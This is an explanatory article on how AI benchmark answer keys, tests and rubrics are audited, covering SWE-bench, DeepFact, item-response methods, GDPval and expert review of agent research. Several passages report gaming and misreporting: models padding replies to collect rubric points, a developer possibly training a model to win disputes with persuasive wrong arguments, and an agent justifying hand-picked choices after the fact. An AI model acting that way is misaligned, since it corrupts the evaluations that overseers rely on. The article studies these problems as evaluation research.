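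Aggarwal and Hu, at Purdue University, checked both benchmarks independently of the companies that made or audited them. They gave two language models each task's instructions and tests, and had them flag the task if the tests would reject any reasonable correct fix. Both models flagged 117 of Verified's 500 tasks (23%) and 258 of Pro's 731 (35%). Among tasks already classed as clearly too strict or clearly fine on earlier evidence, the two models flagged 89% of the strict ones and 4% of the fine ones. The 4% comes only from Verified, so the 35% for Pro is less certain.

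Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the flagged Verified tests and re-ran 2,186 fixes that had failed the originals, and 61% now passed. Some of these fixes may still be wrong, because a looser test also lets through more bad code. When the model had to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed fixes passed. If all the newly passing fixes on flagged tasks were correct, each of the 30 leading entries would gain 33 to 60 tasks, and 28 of them would change rank. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as upper limits. The check also isn't fully independent of OpenAI, because one of the two judges was an OpenAI model and many of the marked tasks came from OpenAI's 2024 screening.

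### Many right answers

A hard physics question usually has one right answer, which few people can find. SWE-bench had no such shortage of experts, because many engineers can read a fix and tell whether it works. But the reviewers had to judge whether the tests would accept every correct fix anyone might write, and they had only one to look at.

Another Django task shows how easily a reviewer can miss an alternative. The issue describes a date field that crashes when someone enters an enormous year. The tests require the repaired field to return "0-0-0". Returning the user's input would also stop the crash, and the field already does this for other invalid dates, but it would fail the tests. A reviewer who has just read the original fix may find "0-0-0" natural and not think of alternatives.

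More reviewers with the same material would probably miss many of the same alternative solutions. A collection of different correct solutions is more useful, and strong models can now supply it. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) applies this idea to SWE-Gym, a similar set of tasks for training models. Its audit counts a test as too strict only after running an alternative fix and confirming that the test rejects it. Someone still has to judge whether the fix was a reasonable response to the issue.

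Tests that are too weak are harder to notice, because people investigate failures more often than passes. Dan and colleagues found a Pro task that called for a cache, which stores data for quick reuse. Its tests covered only what happened when something went wrong, so code that never stored anything would pass. *Veritas* (2026) examined the grading programs for 82 tasks in another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, and found 27 that accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one.

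A benchmark maker can repair an overly strict test by loosening it or by adding the missing requirement to the instructions. A loosened test may accept wrong code. In Aggarwal and Hu's study, the model rewrote one pylint test so loosely that it would accept a file path the issue gave no reason to use. Scale's engineers therefore left the tests alone and changed the instructions. In one task, the tests required the name of a Mac application without its ".app" ending, so the engineers added this unstated requirement to the instructions. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the fix, then wrote a solution from the new instructions. Scale accepted such a repair only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

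## Can models help repair an answer key without marking their own work?

By 2026, the large audits used models to decide which items people should check. Epoch AI had models search FrontierMath for errors, and OpenAI and Scale AI had agents examine the tasks in SWE-bench Pro. This saves experts a lot of time, but a model gains points whenever auditors settle a dispute over the answer key in its favour. A developer that uses its own model to correct a key could end up with one that merely agrees with the model. The obvious protection is to let the model raise objections and have someone else rule on them.

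### Audit-then-score

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, turned this idea into a procedure called audit-then-score. Their benchmark consists of sentences from long research reports that AI systems wrote after searching the web. A model under test has to decide whether the published literature supports each sentence. The key contains a verdict on every sentence and the reasons for it. An audit has five steps:

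1. The model gives its own verdict on every sentence in the current version of the benchmark.
2. Wherever it disagrees with the key, it submits its verdict with evidence and an argument.
3. An auditor, who may be an expert or another model, compares the submission with the reasons in the key and accepts it only if it is stronger.
4. The maintainers put the accepted changes into the key and release a new version.
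5. They score the model against the new version.

Because scoring comes last, a model that answered correctly still gets the point when the key is wrong if it can convince the auditor, but it gets no credit just for disagreeing with the key.

To test whether experts make good auditors, Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students who had published in the fields the reports covered, such as public health and control theory. Each student wrote research questions, received reports on them, and picked the three reports they felt surest about. About a quarter of the sentences they judged were hidden tests with known answers. The researchers had planted errors in 120 of these 143 test sentences. For example, a report on farm soils had estimated one antibiotic-resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells, and the researchers changed this to one per 300.

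Working alone, the students judged 60.8% of the hidden tests correctly. They then audited three successively stronger AI agents, and their accuracy rose to 80.4%, 85.3% and 90.9%. The published percentages for the first audit convert to the following counts.

| Student alone | Agent | Sentences | Student right after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
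| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The agent was right on 104 of the 143 sentences and the students on 87. After the audit, the students were right on 115. They can't simply have copied the agent, since that would have left them at 104.

The rise to 90.9% is less impressive than it looks, though. Most of the hidden tests contained planted errors, so someone who rejected every sentence would have scored 84% on them, although they would have done badly on the ordinary sentences, most of which were sound. The students also had more time for the disputed sentences, and no comparison group reviewed them again without an agent's argument, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the argument from that of the extra time.

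Another weakness is that Huang and colleagues used the key to rank a checker that had helped to write it. The checker, DeepFact-Eval, was their own, and the second and third agents were versions of it. It came first with 83.4%, against 69.1% for the best rival running on the same language model. The hidden tests partly address this weakness, because their verdicts didn't come from any agent and no rival did better than DeepFact-Eval on them.

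The three audits together took the students about half as long as the first, unaided round (34.5% of their time, compared with 65.5%). They could also have skipped some disputes. When Huang and colleagues simulated auditing a random three-quarters of the disputes in each round, the final accuracy was 89.5%.

### Finding suspect items from a table of scores

Audit-then-score needs someone to read an argument about every disputed item. A statistical method can first rank thousands of items by how suspicious they look, using nothing but a table of which models got which items right. It comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, a test-taker of ability θ solves an item of difficulty b with probability

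1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))).

If ability equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50%, and one more unit of ability raises it to 73%. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the table.

Under this statistical model, a stronger test-taker is more likely than a weaker one to answer any given item correctly. An item that weak models pass more often than strong ones breaks this rule, often because the answer key is wrong and weak models sometimes match it by guessing.

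In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), Truong, Tu and colleagues at Stanford measured how well results on each item correlated with results on the rest of the benchmark, since models that pass one item should tend to pass the others. Reviewers then inspected the 50 most suspicious items in each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of the 50 were faulty. One faulty item was a Thai exam question about the number of nouns in a passage. The right answer was seven, but text-recognition software had misread the Thai numeral for seven as a three, so no option was correct.

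These counts include grader errors, such as rejecting "$7.00" because the key has "$7". Under such a broad definition, even unguided checking can find many faults. Reviewers judged about 30 of the first 100 school mathematics questions in GSM8K faulty, and 28 of those were grading problems. The team also tried OpenAI's o1 model as a first reader of the same 100 questions, and 98% of the faults it reported were real. This mostly shows that o1 can recognise two ways of writing the same number, so it is weak evidence that a model can find mistakes in an expert's reasoning.

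*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, from 2026, applied a fuller version of the theory to 114 models and about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. Its formula is

c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, c is the success rate of the weakest models, and d is the success rate of an arbitrarily strong one. A sound item should have d near 1. If c is 0.25 and d is 0, success falls from 25% to nothing as ability rises, which is the mark of a wrong key. The study fits every item twice, with d fixed at 1 and then at 0, and ranks items by how much better the second version fits. One item near the top asks how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The key has 150, as if one of them ate a single apple a day, but the answer is 240.

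GPT-5.4 judged that 95% of the top 200 items had wrong keys, leaving aside those where the choice was a matter of taste. It judged each key after reading other models' arguments for and against it. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models hardly changed the ranking, so it wasn't simply confirming its own answers. But if strong models share a mistake, it will affect both the ranking and GPT-5.4's check.

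The 95% figure is also weak evidence about expert questions, because 842 of the 874 items that the method flagged came from benchmarks that ask which of several replies is best. Only six came from GPQA-Diamond, where the study assumed that the key was right. On those six questions, weak models seemed to guess, while strong models tended to choose the same option, which the key marked wrong. The cause could be a faulty key or a well-designed trap, and the study acknowledges that you can't tell which from a table of scores.

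### When only one or two models can solve an item

Both statistical methods need many models. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80, from at least ten organisations. In the 2026 study, 98% of the top 100 flags were correct with all 114 models, 85% with 15 and 71% with seven.

Even a large panel of models doesn't help with the hardest questions. Suppose that two models out of 80 can solve a physics problem that calls for an exact formula. If the answer key is wrong, all 80 fail, just as they would on a sound problem that no model can solve, so no calculation on passes and failures can tell the two cases apart.

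The 2026 study found 27 items that every ordinary language model had missed. It had to remove them before fitting its model, so it inspected them by hand. In 22 the key was wrong, and in the other five neither reply was clearly better. But nearly all of these items should have been easy for any model, such as a request for a recipe. On a research-level benchmark, many of the items that all models miss are probably too hard for them.

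The models' answers are more informative than the table. If the two strong models independently reach the same formula and it differs from the key, the item deserves a check. Audit-then-score can work with even one strong model, because the auditor judges an argument rather than counting how many models agree. But the auditor must be able to follow that argument, and few people can for these items.

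### Do reviewers give way to a fluent answer?

In the DeepFact experiment's first audit, the agent misjudged 23 sentences that a student had judged correctly. The students accepted the agent's wrong judgment on four of them, or 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 39%. The rate may well be higher for a long derivation, because the students could look up the papers an agent cited, while a physicist checking a new calculation has nothing to look up. A developer could also train a model to win disputes, which would make its wrong arguments more convincing.

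People defer to one another too. In a pilot study, Huang and colleagues found that a second annotator with even a slightly different speciality often went along with the first annotator's verdict, which raised agreement without improving accuracy. Reviewers who read a model's opinion before forming their own, as the PhD students in the Yale physics audit did, may defer to the model in the same way.

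False alarms make this worse. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that prompts tuned to make small models find errors also led them to reject up to 37.3% of correct proofs. In a benchmark of 1,000 items, 50 of them faulty, a checker with that false-alarm rate would wrongly challenge about 354 sound items. If reviewers wrongly accepted 17% of those challenges, they would add about 60 errors to the key, more than the 50 originally there. Labs should therefore measure a model's false-alarm rate on sound items before relying on it to help repair a key.

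Requiring a second approval does not always help. Huang and colleagues tried accepting a change only when both the student and an AI auditor agreed. Accuracy rose from about 86% to 88% after the second audit, but it fell from 90.9% to 90.2% after the third, because the stricter rule also blocked good corrections.

### Models that make the same mistakes

A developer who trusts an answer because several models agree on it may be misled, since models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 MMLU questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was larger for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

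Newer work also finds that models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) found that models with a common origin agreed on 42.0% of their errors and unrelated models on 43.9%, so picking a checker from another family had no advantage.

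If two models each misjudged 10% of items and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.42 between the errors of leading models from different companies when they judged which of two replies was better. With that correlation, both would be wrong on 4.8% of items, nearly five times as many.

Some of this overlap may not be error. These studies count a model as wrong when it disagrees with the key or with a human label. If the key is wrong, two strong models that both find the true answer appear to share a mistake. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes seven questions in MMLU-Pro on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" option. Each question could have a tempting wrong option or a faulty key, and only a person who works through it can tell which. Correcting the keys before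 measuring the overlap would give a fairer figure.

Using a checker that works differently seems to help more than using one from a different company. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the correlation between leading models and weaker open models was only 0.07. *Theoria* (2026) compared three ways of checking solutions. One examines each step as a rewriting of the previous step, and the other two judge the solution as a whole. Fifteen problems misled at least one checker, but only two misled all three. Fifteen is a small number, though, and a weak model can't contribute much on questions that are too hard for it.

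Shared mistakes also affect the comparison of models. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key, weaker models scored too high because they got credit for making the same mistakes as that model, and stronger models scored too low because they lost points wherever they were right and it was wrong. A developer that filled the gaps in a key with its own model's answers would penalise any competitor with a better model.

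### What an audit of failures leaves out

Many audits check only the items where a model disagrees with the key, because these are the easiest to check. This biases the score. For example, suppose a model passes 70 of 100 items, and auditors examine the 30 failures and remove 20 as faulty. That leaves 80 items and raises the score to 87.5%. The table shows how the score changes if some removals were unjustified, or if 10 of the passed items were also faulty.

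| | Items left | Passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | 100 | 70 | 70.0% |
| 20 failures struck out | 80 | 70 | 87.5% |
| The same, with 5 unjustified strikes restored | 85 | 70 | 82.4% |
| 20 failures and 10 faulty passes struck out | 70 | 60 | 85.7% |
| Both corrections | 75 | 60 | 80.0% |

Both corrections lower the score, but an audit of failures alone can reveal only the first, because nobody checks the passes. When auditors throw out a failure, the score can only go up, whether or not they were right to do so.

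In this example, the errors are small compared with the rise from 70% to at least 80%, so the audit's main finding would still hold. A comparison with another model is more easily distorted. Suppose model B also passed 70 items, including the five that the auditors wrongly removed, and failed the 15 that were actually faulty. With only those 15 removed, both models score 82.4%. With all 20 removed, the first model scores 87.5%, but B has 65 passes out of 80, or 81.3%. The two models are equal, but a gap of six points appears because the auditors reviewed only the first model's failures.

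Huang and colleagues' check of SciFact, an older benchmark that pairs scientific claims with abstracts, has this problem. DeepFact-Eval disagreed with SciFact's key on 29 of 188 claims. One claim labeled as supported was that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The abstract reported no convincing link for common variants of the gene, but also a rare mutation that appeared to double the risk, so the label was too sweeping. After reviewing the 29 disputes, Huang and colleagues raised their estimate of DeepFact-Eval's accuracy from 84.6% to 94.7%. They didn't review the 159 claims on which DeepFact-Eval agreed with the key.

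Checking a random sample of the passes is an easy remedy. In the example above, 10 of the 70 passes were faulty, so a sample of 30 would contain about four faulty ones. If the auditors found none in 30, they could be fairly confident that fewer than 10% of the passes were faulty. Epoch went further with FrontierMath and reviewed every problem, whether or not it had been solved.

### Safeguards for a corrected key

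Reviewers are harder to sway if they don't know whose answer they are reading. On 17 of the disputed SciFact claims, Huang and colleagues showed experts the benchmark's reasons and the agent's reasons without saying which was which. The experts reached a decision on 10 and sided with the agent on only four. On another benchmark, ExpertQA, experts who saw neither the original label nor the agent's verdict sided with the agent in 28 of 30 disputes. But they were allowed to consult language models, so this result is less independent than it looks. A stricter design would have reviewers work out their own answer without a model, and only then see the two candidates in random order.

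Hidden tests can measure how well reviewers perform. An organiser could attach fluent but false objections to some sound items, mix these in with the rest, and record how often reviewers accept the objections. DeepFact used hidden sentences for a similar purpose, and when the students later saw the answers, they confirmed 99.3% of them.

Error bounties, which are payments for each confirmed mistake, bring in specialists the organisers would never have found. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam offered such bounties after its release, yet later audits still found many faulty answers. Nobody earns a bounty for confirming that an answer is right, and people hunting for mistakes will start with the items that leading models fail. Bounties therefore have the same bias as an audit of failures, unless the organisers pay more for faults in items that models pass. Organisers also need to require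 evidence and perhaps a small deposit, since anyone can now use a model to produce hundreds of plausible complaints. Bounties are impossible for secret questions, which include most of FrontierMath.

Because an answer key can change, Huang and colleagues want every published score to name the version of the benchmark. They recommend comparing models on a frozen version or re-scoring the models' saved answers against the same version. For their own benchmark, they expect AI auditors to make most future changes, with experts re-auditing it once these changes exceed 5% of the verdicts. The experts would have to check undisputed answers too, because an error shared by the key, the challenger and the AI auditor never leads to a dispute.

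Old versions of an answer key can also help detect memorisation, since a model that matches many of the answers later found to be wrong may have memorised the old key. In the 2026 item-response study, one reward model (a model that scores replies, usually to train other models) matched 78% of the suspect labels in its preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for similar models. This is a reason to search its training data for the benchmark, though the model may also have learned the same bad habits as the people who wrote the labels.

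## How do labs grade expert work that has no single right answer?

An auditor can correct an answer key only if the questions have correct answers, and much expert work has no single right answer. Two good lawyers will draft different contracts for the same client, and two chemists will plan different routes to the same molecule. As models neared the maximum score on closed-ended questions, labs began to grade this kind of work, mostly in two ways. They score it against a rubric that an expert wrote in advance, or they use blind comparison, in which an expert picks the better of a model's work and a professional's without knowing which is which.

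### Points for a research problem

FrontierScience, which OpenAI launched on 16 December 2025, according to eWeek, uses an answer key to grade its short-answer half and rubrics to grade its open-ended Research half. Wang and colleagues recruited 42 former medallists and national-team coaches from the international science olympiads to write the short-answer problems. Forty-five doctoral candidates, postdocs and professors wrote the Research problems, which take at least three to five hours.

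Each Olympiad problem had one expert reviewer besides its writer, and each Research problem had at least two. If the writer and reviewers couldn't agree on a problem, they dropped it. A final review left 100 Olympiad and 60 Research problems for publication, and OpenAI keeps the others private to detect contamination.

The writers also tried their problems on OpenAI's internal models. If a model solved an Olympiad problem, the writer had to change it, and Research problems on which a model scored highly were dropped or heavily reworked. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this filtering puts OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the Olympiad problems and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76%, and OpenAI's lead might have been larger without the filtering.

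Each Research problem has a rubric worth 10 points. One problem is about phthalocyanines, ring-shaped dye molecules whose four units are joined by nitrogen atoms. It asks how changing these nitrogen bridges affects the molecule's electrons, spectra and reactivity, and what method of synthesis makes the changes possible. Three of the rubric's items, in shortened form, are:

| Topic | 1 point | Half a point |
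|---|---|---|
| Limits of the older synthesis | All the bridges form at once in a single step, so chemists have little control over them | Mentions limits, but not the bridges |
| Magnetic resonance spectra | Links the shifted signals to a ring with 16 electrons, an unstable number, and contrasts them with the broad signals of a 17-electron ring | Describes the signals without explaining them |
| Reactivity | Explains why the 16-electron ring reacts so readily, and that hydroxide opens it while hydrazine expands it | Mentions reactivity with little analysis |

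GPT-5 reads each reply with the rubric and awards a total. A reply with at least 7 points passes.

GPT-5.2 passed on 25% of its attempts at the Research problems, which is different from earning 25% of the points. A model that got 6.5 points on every problem would score 0%. The gap between 77% and 25% is a poor measure of how much worse the model is at research than at exam questions, because the two halves have different problems and passing rules. Wang and colleagues also expect the highest attainable score to be lower on the Research half. They didn't give the problems to human experts, so nobody knows how many chemists would get 7 points on the dye problem.

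Newer scores are scarce. As of June 2026, LLM Stats' *FrontierScience Research* listed only one model, Meta's Muse Spark, at 38.3%. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra* announced two later models, but their results tables omit the benchmark.

### Good answers that the rubric leaves out

The dye problem requires "the synthetic methodology" without naming one, but its rubric gives a point for a particular method that uses sulfur compounds called thiolates. A chemist who described a different workable route would lose that point. Most of the other rubric items concern rings with 16 or 17 electrons, though the problem doesn't mention those numbers. A sample reply that Wang and colleagues print beside the rubric discusses rings with 20 and 22 electrons. The SWE-bench tests that required a particular function name had the same fault. This fault should matter more as models improve, because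 a weak model rarely finds a better solution than the expert who wrote the rubric.

*Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, measured how much its rubrics miss. Experts reviewed papers and named the major weaknesses. The rubrics covered 97% of these weaknesses, and the model grading with the rubrics agreed with the expert on 80% of those covered, so about 78% of the experts' main criticisms affected the grade. The rubrics missed most in the papers that the experts criticised most. One expert objected that a paper listed earlier methods without explaining why its own method was designed as it was, but the model gave full credit because the paper included the comparisons.

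These figures cover only weaknesses. Rubric authors probably find it harder to allow for unexpected strengths, because they would have to imagine a solution better than any they know.

A model can also gain points by writing more, since a long reply has more chances to mention something on the grading list. OpenAI adjusts scores for length on HealthBench Professional, a set of medical questions, where it reports 63.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 60.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This discourages padding but may also penalise a reply that needs to be long.

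### Can a model apply the rubric?

Expert time is so expensive that models now do most rubric grading. Even cheap models grade exam answers consistently if they have an expert's answer to compare with. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six low-cost model setups answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams and grade one another's answers. He then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions. He measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers, so a value of 1 means the choice of grader makes no difference.

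Reliability was 0.88 when the models graded with the full rubric and 0.89 when they had only the official answer. When Lin removed the official answer too, reliability fell to 0.63 and scores rose by about seven points out of 100. Nearly all of the rubric's value therefore came from the expert-written answer. Stronger graders didn't help when the rubric was complete. Lin used no human graders, so he showed that the models agreed with one another but not that their grades were right. Research problems also rarely have official answers as complete as those for a school exam.

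Models seem to apply rubrics less faithfully in professional work. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, a rubric raised the correlation between a model's grades and an expert's from 0.20 to 0.63. Human graders using the same rubric reached a correlation of 0.97 with the lead expert. The 0.20 may be unfairly low because someone without financial expertise wrote the instructions for grading without the rubric.

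Two grader models can also disagree about nearly half of individual replies and still rank the tested models in nearly the same order. In *WHBench* (2026), which covers women's health, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gave the same verdict (correct, partly correct or incorrect) on only 51.6% of replies, but their rankings of the models had a correlation of 0.92. This can happen if one grader is consistently stricter. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), GPT-4o-mini gave the higher mark on 99.6% of the replies that the study set aside because GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model disagreed. For one of these replies, the rubric required a statement that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow should stand. The reply argued the opposite, but GPT-4o-mini still gave it a much higher mark than the DeepSeek model did.

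A grader's strictness matters little when the same grader compares several models, but it matters a great deal with a fixed pass mark, because a slightly stricter grader could turn many 7s into 6s. Wang and colleagues report that model and human judgements on FrontierScience did not differ meaningfully, but they also list dependence on the grading model as a limitation. The 25% is best read as GPT-5.2's pass rate with GPT-5 as grader.

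### Comparing a model's work with a professional's

Labs can use a blind comparison without first listing the qualities of good work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used one for tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and property sales. The task writers had an average of 14 years' experience. Each took a piece of work from their own job and supplied the request, any reference files and a finished product, such as a legal memo or a spreadsheet. The average task takes a professional about seven hours. OpenAI, which made the benchmark, has published 220 of its 1,320 tasks.

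Another professional from the same occupation grades a model's work on the published tasks by reading the request and ranking two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison takes over an hour. Each model made three attempts at every task and three people graded each attempt, so evaluating one model takes 1,980 comparisons, or at least 2,000 hours of professional time.

The best model in the paper, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. By April 2026, OpenAI was reporting 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because ties count in the model's favour, a model equal to the professionals would score above 50%. If graders called 10% of comparisons a tie, for example, it would score 55%, which is still far below GPT-5.5's score.

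GDPval is strong evidence that models can produce a well-specified document at least as well as an experienced professional, but weaker evidence that they can do the professional's job, because each request says what to produce and where to find the information. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. GDPval also leaves out tasks that need private data, specialised software, conversations with other people or a lot of unwritten knowledge.

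OpenAI's July and September announcements don't give a newer win rate against professionals. The July one gives results from GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval run by Artificial Analysis. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, the first GDPval-AA had Gemini 3 Pro compare the work of two models and turned the results into Elo ratings, which chess also uses. OpenAI reported a rating of 1,748 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1,760 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Under the usual Elo formula, that 12-point gap means Fable 5 would win about 52% of comparisons between the two.

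In the latest version, Artificial Analysis ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with a rating of 1,866. Artificial Analysis (2026) reset the scale in September, so this is not a 106-point gain over Fable 5. *GDPval-AA v2*, on the reference site systems-analysis.ru, reports that professionals' work still anchors the scale, but readers can't tell from a rating alone how often a model beats a professional. Ratings can also keep rising without any expert looking at the work.

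### Polish and hidden errors

Choosing the better of two products is easier than writing an answer key, but the judge still has to be able to find mistakes in either one. A judge can see a bad layout at once but may need an hour to find a wrong formula in a spreadsheet.

GDPval's results suggest that appearance affects grades a lot. Claude Opus 4.1, which did especially well on formatting and slide layout, came first, ahead of GPT-5, which did especially well on accuracy. Patwardhan and colleagues then gave GPT-5 long instructions that made it check its files for visual faults. This removed the black squares that had appeared in over half of its PDFs, and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

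Graders can reasonably reward good layout, since clients care about it too. But they may overlook serious errors in an attractive document, and GDPval doesn't measure how often this happens. An organiser could measure it by planting mistakes, as in the DeepFact experiment. Aids to judges, such as debate between models, may also help.

Graders may sometimes have known whose work they were reading, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. They could then have scored work lower because they dislike AI writing, or higher because they trust a particular model.

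A win rate also counts a narrow loss the same as a disastrous one. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other professionals to review the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. These reviewers most often rated its work acceptable but not as good. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% for work that would be harmful or dangerously wrong in real use. In another 23%, the reviewer disagreed with the first grader and preferred GPT-5's version. There are no such ratings for the human experts' losing work, so the study can't show whether people make dangerous mistakes less often than GPT-5.

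### Researchers grade attempts at their own questions

Someone who has spent months on a problem should be much harder to impress with a polished document. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used such people as judges in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave an AI agent the main question from each. One question was about the personas that language models can adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a model can handle. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to write its own paper on each question. A researcher who had worked on the original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as a conference submission.

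Both authors rejected the agent's work, scoring it 2 and 1 out of 6. On the second question, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. David Africa, who reviewed the other, found that the agent had hand-picked the personality traits it studied and seemed to have justified its choices afterwards. The agent did almost all the engineering without help, and both reviewers thought its first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own. But it gave up on those ideas after small experiments and finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

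Models also reviewed the drafts and noticed many of the same faults, but they listed the serious ones among many minor ones. Their usual verdict was "weak reject", milder than either author's. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. Since both papers were bad, the study can't show whether these reviewers would have recognised a good one.

The authors may have been biased. They knew that an AI had written the papers, they had already answered the questions in their own way, and they were co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. But drawing a general conclusion from a few failed attempts is a mistake no matter who points it out, and the reviews and one of the two papers are public. More seriously, no human researcher had six days to answer the same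 question, so we can't tell how much of the failure was due to the short time. The agent left some of its budget unspent, though, which suggests that more time alone would not have helped much.

Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail at research. GPT-5.6 Sol made similar mistakes on one of the questions, but stronger models have come out since. In Jaffe and Sherburn's later study, Opus 5.5 beat the best human attempts at choosing experiments, but those tasks gave quick feedback and these two questions did not. Still, in the summer of 2026 experts could find real, serious faults in a leading model's open-ended work, while many of its apparent faults on closed-ended questions were errors in the answer key.

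This kind of judge is also hard to find, for the reasons Miles Wang gave. Each test needs a good unpublished paper and an author willing to spend days on a review.

### When the experts disagree

In GDPval, two professionals who graded the same work agreed 71% of the time, counting half an agreement when only one of them called it a tie. An automatic grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the professionals 66% of the time. Two graders who tossed coins would agree 50% of the time, so the professionals were 21 points better than chance and the automatic grader was 16 points better.

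How often graders agree by chance also depends on the model they are grading. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, and two graders who each picked it at random 12.5% of the time would agree on 78% of comparisons. High agreement about a weak model is therefore poor evidence of the graders' skill. The automatic grader agreed with professionals less often on OpenAI's strongest models, possibly because models tend to rate writing in their own style more highly.

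Disagreement between graders pulls win rates towards 50%. If one product is always truly better and graders make independent mistakes, 71% agreement means each grader picks the better product about 82% of the time. A model whose work was better on 90% of tasks would then win only about 76% of its comparisons, and a model whose work was better on 10% would win about 24%. Having more people grade each task can correct for this error.

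Adding graders doesn't help if the experts want different things. A cautious lawyer and a commercially minded one may each be right about which contract is better for their own clients, so the result depends on who is on the panel. Such differences can be large. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which the NeurIPS conference had separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and each would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Those two figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers. Two committees that accepted a quarter at random would disagree on 37.5% of the decisions, so the real committees did better than chance, but not by much.

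A model can even agree with experts more than they agree with one another. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), experts and models checked which claims appeared in answers to medical questions. The average Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.48 between two experts and 0.59 between an expert and the better model. Higher agreement doesn't make the model a better judge, because a model can achieve it by always giving the majority view, even when most of the experts are wrong. Suppose each expert departs from the majority view on a different 10% of the claims. Any two experts then agree on 80%, while a model that always gives the majority view agrees with each of them on 90%.

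Before looking at the results, the Redpine evaluators decided they would approve a model as a grader only if agreement among the experts reached a set minimum. It didn't, so they approved neither model. Agreement also varied widely by subject, from 0.75 on sepsis to 0.20 on immunology, on a similar scale. The immunology figure comes from only 16 claims, but if it is roughly right, a model's score in that subject depends mostly on which expert graded it.

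## Can a test work when nobody knows the answer in advance?

Mathematicians who read a proof carefully usually come to agree on whether it is correct, often even when they could not have found the proof themselves, because checking tends to be easier than solving. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while with pencil and paper, but anyone can confirm in seconds that 83 × 97 works. A test made of such tasks needs a reliable way to check answers but no answer key, so its questions can be harder than any its writers can solve. To check answers, benchmark makers have used expert readers, computer programs, later events that settle the question, and contradictions between a model's own answers.

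### Experts read the proofs: First Proof

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) contains ten questions from the research of the eleven mathematicians who wrote it. They had proved each answer in roughly five pages or less but had not published the proofs. They posted the questions on 5 February and kept the proofs encrypted until releasing them about a week later.

The organisers knew the answers, but a theorem can have many proofs, so an expert has to read the argument in each entry to grade it, not just compare it with the official proof. Partly for this reason, and because ten questions are so few, the organisers didn't call the set a benchmark or formally grade the entries.

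OpenAI gave all ten questions to an unreleased model. Howlett's *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* (2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought six of the solutions had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) gave the number as at least five. The company had changed its mind about problem 2 after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis, and several other solutions were still under review.

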